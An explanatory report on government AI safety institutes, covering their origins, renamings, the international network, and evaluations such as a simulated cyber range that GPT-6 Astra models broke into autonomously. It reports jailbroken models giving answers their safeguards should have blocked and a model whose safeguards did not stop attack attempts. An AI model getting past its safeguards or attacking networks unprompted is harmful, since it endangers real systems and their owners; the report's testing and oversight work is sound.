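# AI safety institutes: technical research, policy functions and the search for Chinese counterparts

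## What an AI safety institute is and how the model spread

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body whose technical staff study and test the most advanced AI systems. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. These two now belong to an international network with institutes, or offices that do similar work, from eight other jurisdictions. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up an institute too. Both founding institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, and some bodies that do the same work never had it in theirs.

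### Frontier models and safety evaluations

The institutes concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and plan a trip, whereas a narrow system does one job. Because capabilities have improved, a model that counted as frontier in 2023 no longer does.

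Governments put the idea into a diplomatic text, the Bletchley Declaration, at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. As quoted in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the declaration covers both deliberate misuse of models and "unintended issues of control", where a model does something its makers did not intend. The signatories were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also conceded that the risks were hard to predict because nobody fully understood what these models could do.

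Hence the testing. A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, or of how well its safeguards hold. In its early rounds the UK institute checked whether models could help with cyberattacks, whether they had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, and whether they could carry out long sequences of actions in ways that people would struggle to control. It also tried "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get a model past its own safeguards. In November 2024 the UK and US institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American developer Anthropic. Under jailbreaking it gave "answers that should have been prevented", according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*

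Some evaluations compare many models at once. The AI Security Institute, as the UK body is now called, measured how far openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones at hacking. It found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use such figures to estimate how soon a worrying ability will be available to anyone with the hardware to run it.

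### Why governments wanted their own experts

Testing AI models for dangerous abilities began outside government. Araujo and colleagues say it took off in late 2022 and early 2023, inside AI companies and a few non-profit research groups, and judge that the independent testers could not keep up with industry's pace. Governments that wanted to know what a new model could do before its release largely had to ask the company selling it. Oliver Ilott, who directed the UK institute in 2024, told a symposium at Stanford that the "core problem for governments is one of ignorance", and warned that policymakers would keep being surprised.

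The case for creating a body inside the state, rather than hiring consultants, rests on what a state can get that an outside group can't. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies are more willing to hand over a model if they suspect they would otherwise be forced to later. They add that a government body may see sensitive information from other agencies, and that it runs less risk of capture by industry than an industry-led one. They rightly hedge these claims, because the institutes were about a year old when they wrote. The claim about access to models has the best support, since the US institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI without any legal power to demand them.

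The US and UK institutes recruited better than one might expect of government bodies. The US institute hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and the UK institute hired Geoffrey Irving, known for work on having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge spot errors.

### From a British taskforce to a dozen jurisdictions

The UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding ("foundation model" was a common term for a large general-purpose model). It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month of the Bletchley summit. The United States announced its own institute the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. By the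 autumn of 2024, the British institute had dozens of researchers and funding until 2030, while the American one had around a dozen staff and $10 million.

Japan followed with its own institute in February 2024. The institute drew on the country's role in the Hiroshima Process, the G7 talks on AI governance that Japan had led the year before. According to Digital Watch, many of its members work there part-time and keep their jobs in industry.

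Later institutes took different forms. The European Union opened its AI Office in early 2024 to enforce its AI law, the AI Act, and gave safety to one of the office's five units. Singapore gave the role to an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre, and South Korea presented its institute at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Canada announced an institute in April 2024 and founded it that November, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. France, which had an AI evaluation centre in 2024, now takes part in international work through INESIA, its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. Kenya announced its own initiative. Australia announced its institute only on 25 November 2025, a year after joining the international network as a founding member.

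In 2024, Araujo and colleagues asked whether a second wave of institutes might address innovation and the benefits of AI alongside safety. They had in mind France and India, where the debate was more about health, education and agriculture. The German case suggests that the model is not yet fixed. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) describe a body whose scope was still unsettled after the formal decision of 8 June 2026, and argue for founding it as a GmbH, a private limited company, for reasons of pay and flexibility.

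### The definition

The most useful definition comes from Araujo and colleagues, who compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and called them the "first wave". They found four things in common:

- They are governmental. Each belongs to a ministry or to an agency under one.
- They are technical. Specialists in AI make up the core of the staff, and the work starts from evidence about how models behave.
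- They have a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI.
- They have no regulatory powers, meaning no legal authority to demand information, forbid a release or impose a penalty.

Inside those limits the institutes do research, help to write standards and cooperate across borders, and evaluation runs through all of it.

Araujo and colleagues also set out what an AI safety institute is not. It is not a ministry for everything to do with AI, because hospitals, banks and schools already have authorities that know them better. Ilott likewise argued that one institution for every AI risk would be "like duplicating government itself". It is not a large bureaucracy, because a small group of experts can change course as fast as the technology does. It also does not regulate, which spares it political fights and procedure.

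The definition rests on only three cases, and one of them fits loosely. Japan's institute announced that it would not conduct research and development and planned to draw on evaluations from its partners abroad, so it is technical in its subject more than in its output. The EU AI Office does not meet the fourth criterion, because it can investigate companies and require them to correct violations. Yet it tests models and represents the EU whenever the institutes meet. A looser definition works better for comparing countries: a government-backed body with technical staff and a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, whatever its current name. Whether it also regulates is a separate question for each body.

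### The international network

Governments signalled their plan for a network of AI safety institutes in the Seoul Statement of Intent of 21 May 2024, and the institutes launched it in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the American institute as first chair. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called its members "technical organisations" and named four areas of joint work: research, testing, shared guidance on interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

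The members had already run one test together, according to NIST's fact sheet on the San Francisco launch (2024). American, British and Singaporean experts led the exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its command of several languages and its tendency to invent facts, none of which is a dangerous ability. They wanted to learn whether institutes in different countries would get comparable results, and found that small differences in method could affect the outcome.

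China was not a member and had signalled no obvious candidate at the time. A Chinese AI Safety Network existed, but Araujo and colleagues found that it had weak links to the government, no Chinese-language website and no clear record of its own projects. China did not present an official counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, until February 2025. It is therefore unclear whether the founding members would have admitted a Chinese counterpart if there had been one.

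A year later the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the UK coordinates. The British institute announced the change on 8 December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego the week before, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported. In 2024 the members had wanted a common understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations". The aim stated in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* is to measure and evaluate what advanced AI can do, and it no longer includes ways of reducing the risks. When the network met in Seoul in July 2026, it still had its original ten members and had just finished its first guide to good practice. The guide, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice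 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises, is for outside evaluators and covers topics such as choosing benchmarks, keeping logs and making results comparable. This programme is narrower than the 2024 one, and probably easier for ten governments with different politics to agree on.

### The British renaming

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better matched a focus on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The government said the institute "will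 not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

People disagreed about how much had changed. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, saw a pivot from safety to national security. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports both reactions. Hogarth is closer to right about the testing, since the 2024 evaluations were already mostly about hacking, chemistry, biology and loss of control. But the institute's stated remit did shrink. When it launched in 2023, its goal was to "explore all the risks", according to eWeek.

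Loss of control remained within the institute's remit. In a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, Kyle warned that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). The institute also legally remained a directorate of the science and technology department.

### The two American renamings

On 3 June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been justified as national security. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out the new duties. The centre was to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks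 and biological and chemical weapons, assess adversaries' AI systems and look for hidden backdoors in them, and defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. That last duty differs sharply from the mission statement the institute had agreed with nine partners seven months earlier.

The renamed centre stayed inside NIST, its agreements with developers stayed voluntary, and it still had no power to block a release. Its national-security testing also predated the new name. In November 2024 the institute had begun to lead a taskforce on such testing with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments.

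Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, read the change as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, argues the opposite, that the core mission continued under another name. The centre's later record partly supports both readings, because its purposes changed much more than its daily work. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed its focus areas as the spread of AI through the American economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment and protection from adversaries. But the centre continued testing, and by June 2026 it had new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that covered evaluation both before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands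 Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The second renaming followed a government-wide change in terminology and had little to do with the centre itself. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, by 12 October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) covered plans to move three of the centre's senior officials.

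AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), whereas the federal term covers AI of every kind, so newcomers could wrongly infer from CAISSI's name that it now studies hypothetical machines. Its six duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of June 2025. The only visible edits are that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces the name of a particular NIST laboratory. The centre still evaluates frontier models before their release, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft guide to measuring "SI-driven uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

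## What the institutes do: testing, research, standards and cooperation

Araujo and colleagues sort the work of the first institutes into three core functions: research, standards and cooperation. In their research, the institutes study how advanced AI behaves and how to make it safer. Their standards work is more prescriptive, as they write guidelines and protocols to change how companies and governments handle AI. They also help companies, governments and scientists work together.

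The institutes' three functions, research, standards and cooperation, all depend on testing. Staff who design a test of a model's hacking ability are doing research. If other testers adopt their procedure, it starts to become a standard. Two governments that have run the same test on the same model have specific results to discuss. Araujo and colleagues add that tests are useful to officials, who can decide in advance what they will do if a model passes or fails.

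### Four kinds of research

The institutes' most visible research is testing particular models. According to Araujo and colleagues, only the British institute had published much of this work by autumn 2024, while the American one had detailed plans.

The institutes put a good deal of effort into improving the tests themselves. The British institute (AISI) released Inspect, its software for building and running evaluations, for anyone to use. One practical question is how long a model should keep trying before the tester records a failure. If the tester stops too early, a capable model looks harmless. In 2025, members of the international network raised the limit in a hacking test from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the higher limit produced almost no additional successes, but the testers warned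 that more capable models might make better use of it.

Foundational safety research is the study of how to make AI systems in general safe, or how to show that they are. The British institute has worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. A test result can be evidence in such an argument, but someone still has to show that the test covers the danger in question.

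Institutes also fund outside researchers. The British institute runs a grant programme for AI safety research, and Araujo and colleagues treat such funding as a way to build up a young field. Grants let an institute with a small staff support more research than it could do itself, though the expertise they fund stays outside the institute.

### One evaluation from start to finish

On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published its results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far.

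Every evaluation starts with choosing a risk. Hacking was already among the institute's main concerns, but its existing test had become too easy to reveal much about the limits of the best models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) recounts that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Four publicly released models had completed it by the summer, according to CAISI (2026).

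Next, the testers build the task in a cyber range, a simulated network where an attacker can do no real damage. The institute spent five months building this range, Zero Energy, with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security authority, helped to review the design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, notes that the institute's earlier ranges had a weak path built in for models to find, whereas Zero Energy had none. That makes the test more realistic but failures harder to interpret, because until some model succeeds, nobody can be sure that there is a way in.

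The institute then needs access to the model. It tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Evaluating a model before its public release is called pre-deployment testing. The model's cyber safeguards were off, which normally requires the developer's help. Testing with safeguards off shows what a model can do, while testing with them on shows what an ordinary user could get out of it.

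An institute without legal powers is weakest at getting access to models. Araujo and colleagues cite press reports from 2024 that companies had failed to cooperate with the British institute, which the institute denied. Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, add that sending a model questions may not be enough. Thorough testers may also want to examine its internal workings or try versions from before the final stages of training.

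The institute gave each model a goal, administrative control of the research part of the network, and no further guidance. It scored each run only on whether the model reached the goal.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | n/a | n/a |

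GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, nearly thirty times the standard limit in the network's 2025 hacking test. The warning about more capable models was justified. Two of the three models succeeded, which shows that there was a way in and that GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest, could not find it.

The test conditions limit what these figures show. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, had no real users and did not rely on the cloud services that most organisations use. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position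 than the institute had intended.

Most of these conditions made the task easier. But the institute noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The results are strong evidence that a model can break into a small, fairly well-protected network on its own, but much weaker evidence that it could break into a bank's network that staff watch day and night.

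After scoring a model, an institute reports the results to the developer. A developer that gets them before launch can still add protections, but it decides whether to release the model. When Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, the American institute also received the results. Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra ended on 13 November, OpenAI launched the model around the middle of the month, and the institute published its results on 1 December.

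The last step is publication, when institutes choose how much to reveal. The Canadian institute, in an article that the AI Security Institute summarises, recommends openness about a test's purpose and method but would withhold dangerous details such as working jailbreaks. It also worries about contamination, in which test questions leak into the training data of later models and spoil the test. For Zero Energy, the British institute published a short summary and a technical report with a long list of caveats. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The NCSC urged organisations to reassess their defences.

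### How others can use the result

The Zero Energy result is most directly useful for OpenAI's own risk ratings. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. The institute said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached this level.

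Zero Energy bears mainly on the second condition, since the models received a goal and worked out the rest. It is weaker evidence on the first, which concerns "many" real systems, because it used a single simulated network. OpenAI had announced before GPT-6 Astra came out that its own early tests could not rule out the Critical level, so the institute's result probably confirmed the rating more than it caused it. Outside confirmation is still useful when the company that assigns the rating also sells the model.

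Tests lead to standards less directly. No standards body would adopt Zero Energy itself, since publishing the range in full would spoil it as a test. But the choices behind it could become general advice on how large a budget to give the model, how many attempts to allow, and which flaws in the setup to disclose. The network's July 2026 guide already gives such advice on "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. The guide builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2.

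Governments can use a shared test as a common scale. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, just before the planned release of its weights (the files that let anyone run a model on their own hardware). On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 still completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had initial access. The joint assessment gave officials in London and Washington the same figures for discussing the model's release. The British institute expects to test models from other developers, which would allow similar comparisons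 at a higher level of difficulty.

### Developing a standard and setting one

Most institutes help develop standards by identifying the best existing practice and writing it down as a procedure that others can repeat. They do not take part in the next stage, setting standards, which turns that procedure into a rule that others are expected, and often obliged, to follow.

Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization normally do both, but they are slow, partly because they have to consult widely. Araujo and colleagues think the institutes' main contribution is the speed and specialist knowledge they can bring to the existing process. In Britain, the institute develops testing methods and leaves the setting of standards to the AI Standards Hub, led by the Alan Turing Institute. Japan's institute has compared the country's AI guidelines for business with NIST's framework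 for managing AI risk, so that companies can see how the two correspond.

The EU AI Office goes furthest towards setting standards. Its codes of practice under the EU's AI Act are voluntary, but a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law's duties, which include evaluating models, reporting serious incidents and protecting against cyberattacks. A company that declines must prove its compliance by more burdensome means, so a testing method can become close to an obligation.

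The line between research and standards can be unclear. In July 2024, for example, the US institute published the first public draft of NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. "Dual-use" means a model could serve harmful purposes as well as useful ones. The draft advises developers on how to list the main threats, define the level of risk they will not exceed, and protect a model from theft.

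Araujo and colleagues discuss the guidance twice, first as an example of the American institute's applied research and later as one of NIST's steps towards setting standards, though they concede that none of those steps sets a standard yet. It fits best as an early stage of developing a standard. It goes beyond research because it is meant to tell developers what to do, but they don't have to follow it. Its influence depends on whether companies, standards bodies or regulators adopt it.

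### Companies, governments and scientific consensus

An institute's links with companies mostly concern access to models and the exchange of test results. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Companies have an interest in dealing with one network of institutes instead of ten separate testers, but they have reason to fear that their trade secrets will pass from one government to another.

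Links between governments range from exchanges of information to shared staff and equipment. Variengien and Martinet describe a British agreement with the United States that includes exchanges of personnel, and one with Canada that covers computing resources for safety research. They expect differences in legal powers to hinder this cooperation. The EU AI Office is legally entitled to extensive access to models, whereas an institute that depends on a company's goodwill may have to promise confidentiality in return for access.

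Building scientific consensus is a slower form of cooperation. Its main product is the international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which 30 jurisdictions commissioned at the Bletchley summit. The British institute ran the project, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it. The report's founding statement ruled out new research and policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on a summary of the evidence. Araujo and colleagues considered it an open question who should take over the work and keep it representative.

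### When three institutes run the same test

Cooperation on testing only works if scores from different institutes are comparable. In the network's 2024 pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, the American, British and Singaporean teams used public sets of questions, documented their settings and met every week, but their scores still differed. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores.

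All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it write out its reasoning on a set of school mathematics problems, but Singapore at first got a score of 89.9% and the Americans got 96.4%. When the teams compared their code and records, they traced the differences to how their software extracted the answer from the model's text and how much text the model could write. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The British score was 94.8%.

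The gap was larger on a reading test that included questions the text did not answer. The test's score combines how much of the right answer the model gave with how little wrong material it added.

| Institute | Instructions to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | detailed, with written reasoning | 82.7 |
| Singapore | basic, with four examples | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | basic, with no examples | 73.3 |

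None of these scores is a mistake. The American team had put more work into its instructions and got better performance from the model. A government should look at the highest score to learn what a determined attacker could achieve, but may prefer a lower one to learn how the model serves an ordinary user. Three cooperating teams differed by nine points on a reading test, so officials should be wary of comparing two institutes' results on hacking without first comparing their methods.

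The network ran a second exercise in February 2025, testing how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A third exercise later that year tested AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The published participant lists for the second and third exercises include every member of the network except the United States.

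In the third exercise, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, and Britain led the work on hacking. The testers also checked a popular shortcut, using one AI model to judge another's behaviour. The two judge models disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient. In the hacking tests, faults in the simulated computers affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so the testers' setup may have caused some of the failures. AISI recommends checking that success was possible before counting a failure. The setup error in Zero Energy shows that such faults can also make a model look more capable than it is.

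### Other lists of roles

Araujo and colleagues divide the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation, whereas Variengien and Martinet divide it into evaluating AI systems, doing foundational research and helping others to exchange information. Standards are not among Variengien and Martinet's main functions, but they say elsewhere in the article that institutes could help to set international standards and agree on how much computing power should bring a model under regulation. They seem to regard standards as something that follows from good testing and shared information rather than as a separate job.

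Araujo and colleagues' overview of seven jurisdictions lists what each body does rather than what they all have in common. Most of its data come from a 2024 survey by Alex Petropoulos, published by the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank. The overview lists evaluation separately from research, and its entry for the EU includes regulation, which is not one of the three core functions.

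Marta Ziosi and colleagues at the Oxford Martin School, a research centre at the University of Oxford, considered the institutes' roles in domestic and international governance. Araujo and colleagues cite them for two proposals that would enlarge the international role: creating regional institutes for groups of smaller countries, and basing the international scientific report permanently within the network.

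The threefold scheme is the most useful of these for comparing countries, because it distinguishes bodies that do research from bodies that tell others what to do. Evaluation would be a poor basis for comparison, since six of the seven jurisdictions in the 2024 overview listed it. The scheme's weakness is that "research" can cover very different amounts of work by an institute's own staff. Japan's 2024 entry included evaluations, although its institute planned at the time to rely on tests from partners abroad. The institute has since helped to lead a joint exercise.

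## How to tell a technical body from a policy body

The work an AI safety institute's own staff produce is a better guide to what it can do than its list of core functions, because nearly every institute lists research. A technical body mainly produces new measurements, methods or research through its own staff. A policy body mainly produces rules, guidance, advice or agreements, usually based on evidence produced elsewhere.

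Two publications from 2026 illustrate the difference. The British institute's Zero Energy results showed governments how often, how fast and how cheaply certain models could take over a hardened network, which nobody had known before. The Japanese institute's guidebook for chief AI officers, released in March, advises companies on how to create a senior post for managing AI. The guidebook may well affect more companies, but writing it did not require testing a model.

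### Signs of a technical body

The most direct sign of a technical body is original measurement, meaning that the institute ran a test itself and got a new result. Expert work on other people's results doesn't count, however useful it is. In March 2026, for example, Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026) announced the institute's Korean edition of the international scientific report on AI safety. The institute's specialists had translated the text and added examples of Korean law and technology, but the evidence came from abroad.

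The share of researchers on the staff is easy to count but is a less reliable sign of a technical body. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), the Japanese Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening Japan's institute, puts the British institute's staff at more than 200 in September 2025, including 90 experts. If that is right, specialists made up less than half the staff of the best-known technical body. The number of people who run experiments probably matters more than their share, because a team of 90 can cover several risks at once, which a team of nine cannot do.

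Early access to unreleased models suggests that developers take a tester seriously. In *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, the think tank CFG reports that some developers told it they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was the first. But an institute can lose access without losing skill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the two companies would not let the British institute test their new models. Anthropic had already declined once that month. By 10 November the institute was testing an unreleased OpenAI model. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) attributes this instability to the fact that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models. Access is therefore evidence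 about an institute at a particular moment and doesn't belong in the definition.

A signed agreement with a developer is even weaker evidence that an institute is a technical body. Japan's institute has memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office lists the main subjects of the Anthropic memorandum as sharing information about evaluations, developing tools and benchmarks, and exchanging views on where the technology is heading, but it does not list early access to models.

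Computing resources are harder for outsiders to see, but an institute needs them to test agents over long tasks and to run downloadable models on hardware it controls. The Cabinet Office noted that foreign institutes had prepared dedicated test systems and computing power, but Japan's had not.

### Signs of a policy body

Policy bodies publish guidance and hold consultations, in which companies and the public comment on proposed rules. They also advise ministers, often in private, so outsiders may have to infer this work from a body's formal duties. A mandate to negotiate for a government is perhaps the clearest sign of a policy body, because technical research does not require one. Some policy bodies are research centres, such as Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance in Beijing.

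An institute's description of itself can also help, if one considers what its stated duties require. The Japanese institute, which calls itself J-AISI in English, listed three roles for itself in a July 2026 presentation (J-AISI, 2026): supporting the government, acting as the national hub for AI safety, and building international consensus. The first includes examining evaluation methods and creating standards, but an institute could perform all three roles without testing a model.

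### A matter of degree

Most institutes, including the most technical, show signs of both kinds. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, sets out the practices and controls that the institute thinks developers most urgently need. The institute did not want to impose requirements, but hoped that the practices could later inform formal standards. This guidance is a policy output, but the institute remains a technical body because the guidance draws on three years of its own testing, and because measurements and research still make up most of what it produces.

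Every AI safety institute falls somewhere between a laboratory that never gives advice and a negotiating office that never runs experiments, and it can move closer to either as its budget and duties change.

An institute moves towards the technical end of the scale by producing evidence about AI systems, and being able to understand that evidence is not enough. According to the *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (J-AISI, 2026), for example, members of the Japanese institute's standards team chaired the committees that drafted two Japanese AI standards, JIS Q 42005 and JIS Q 42006, and held six meetings on each. They also served as secretaries for parts of the international committee on AI standards. This work requires a good grasp of the technology, but it does not produce measurements of any model.

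A publication can use quantitative methods without being technical. The South Korean institute issues a quarterly forecast. For the edition announced in Korea AISI's *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026), analysts extracted keywords from three months of news coverage, mapped the links between them and calculated how central each word was. "Regulation" came first on two of their measures. A group of experts then wrote three scenarios for the future of AI governance. The forecast is policy analysis because the analysts measured news coverage rather than an AI system.

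### Japan: from guides to measurements

Japan's institute is the hardest case for the definition because it announced in 2024 that it would do no research and development of its own. Araujo and colleagues still grouped it with the British and American institutes because of the characteristics the three shared, but its main output at the time made it a policy body.

It remained one for about two years. Its main publications were guides to evaluation, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), data quality and the handling of AI incidents. It and the economy ministry also ran the study group on the government's AI Guidelines for Business.

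In its annual report, dated 31 March 2026, the institute describes an open-source evaluation tool that "we developed" and published in September 2025. But the Cabinet Office's draft plan, dated a week later, says the institute lacked the money and staff to build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself. According to the plan, the institute had hired NEC, a Japanese technology company, and others to build a tool that automatically checks for harmful answers, and had published it under its own name. It had also given other countries a dataset for testing models in Japanese, but the National Institute of Informatics had made it. The Cabinet Office therefore concluded that the institute itself had produced only guides for companies.

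The Cabinet Office was arguing for more resources, so it had a motive to stress the institute's weaknesses. Still, its account specifies who did the work, and the institute's annual report also describes in-house testing as a task for the future. The definition of a technical body includes the words "made by its own staff" for cases like this one. A partner that judged Japan's institute by its published software would have overestimated what its staff could do in a joint test.

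The government then set aside 8.8 billion yen (about £44 million at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office used) in a supplementary budget to strengthen the institute, compared with 380 million yen a year earlier. Plans for the money include evaluation tools, test systems, computing, and robot safety research that the institute would commission from another national laboratory. In December 2025 the prime minister called for an institute of about 200 people, similar in size to Britain's, but the draft plan would only expand the staff from about 30 to 60 within a year and 100 by the 2028 fiscal year.

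By July 2026 the institute had merged six teams into three, including one called "Evaluation & Research". By October it had published scores for several models' ability to write attack code. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai, averaged 2.80 points out of 16, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*, a Japanese news article (Akinai [春夏冬], 2026), reports these scores. On 30 October the institute published a test of the next model in the series, GLM-5.3, which was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at writing attack code, according to the same outlet (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*, 2026).

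These are original measurements of a dangerous ability, and they move Japan towards the technical side. How far depends partly on whether the institute's own staff or a contractor ran the tests. The institute also still produces guides and works on standards. In May 2026 its director, Akiko Murakami (村上, 2026), still described its aim in *JAI-Trust* as making Japan the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI in. In late 2026 the institute is best described as a policy body that has begun to do technical work. Araujo and colleagues' 2024 classification fits it better now than it did then.

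### Singapore: an existing research centre

Singapore had a shorter route to a technical institute because it started with an existing research centre. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University received a S$50 million (about US$37 million) grant in 2022, two years before it became the country's AI safety institute. According to CFG, the centre works on testing and evaluation, the safe design and deployment of models, and ways of showing where AI-generated content comes from. In September 2024, when most institutes were still hiring, CFG reported that Singapore had already red-teamed a frontier model.

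Singapore then helped lead all three of the international network's early joint tests. It also runs a regular red-teaming challenge for international participants. Japan's institute brought private security companies to the January 2026 round so they could learn the techniques.

The Cabinet Office sorts countries into three models. It lists only Britain and the United States as doing evaluations inside government, and groups Singapore with Canada and South Korea as countries that offer practical guidance and draw on outside researchers. That may describe Singapore's strategy, but it understates its technical work, since Singapore's own staff have run tests alongside the British and American teams. Judged by its main output, Singapore's institute is a technical body, although its record is stronger on languages, fraud and data leaks than on the most dangerous AI abilities.

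### Canada: funding on one side, testing on the other

Canada announced its institute with C$50 million over five years. It divided the work between CIFAR, a research organisation that supports projects led by academics, and the National Research Council, a government agency that carries out projects for the state.

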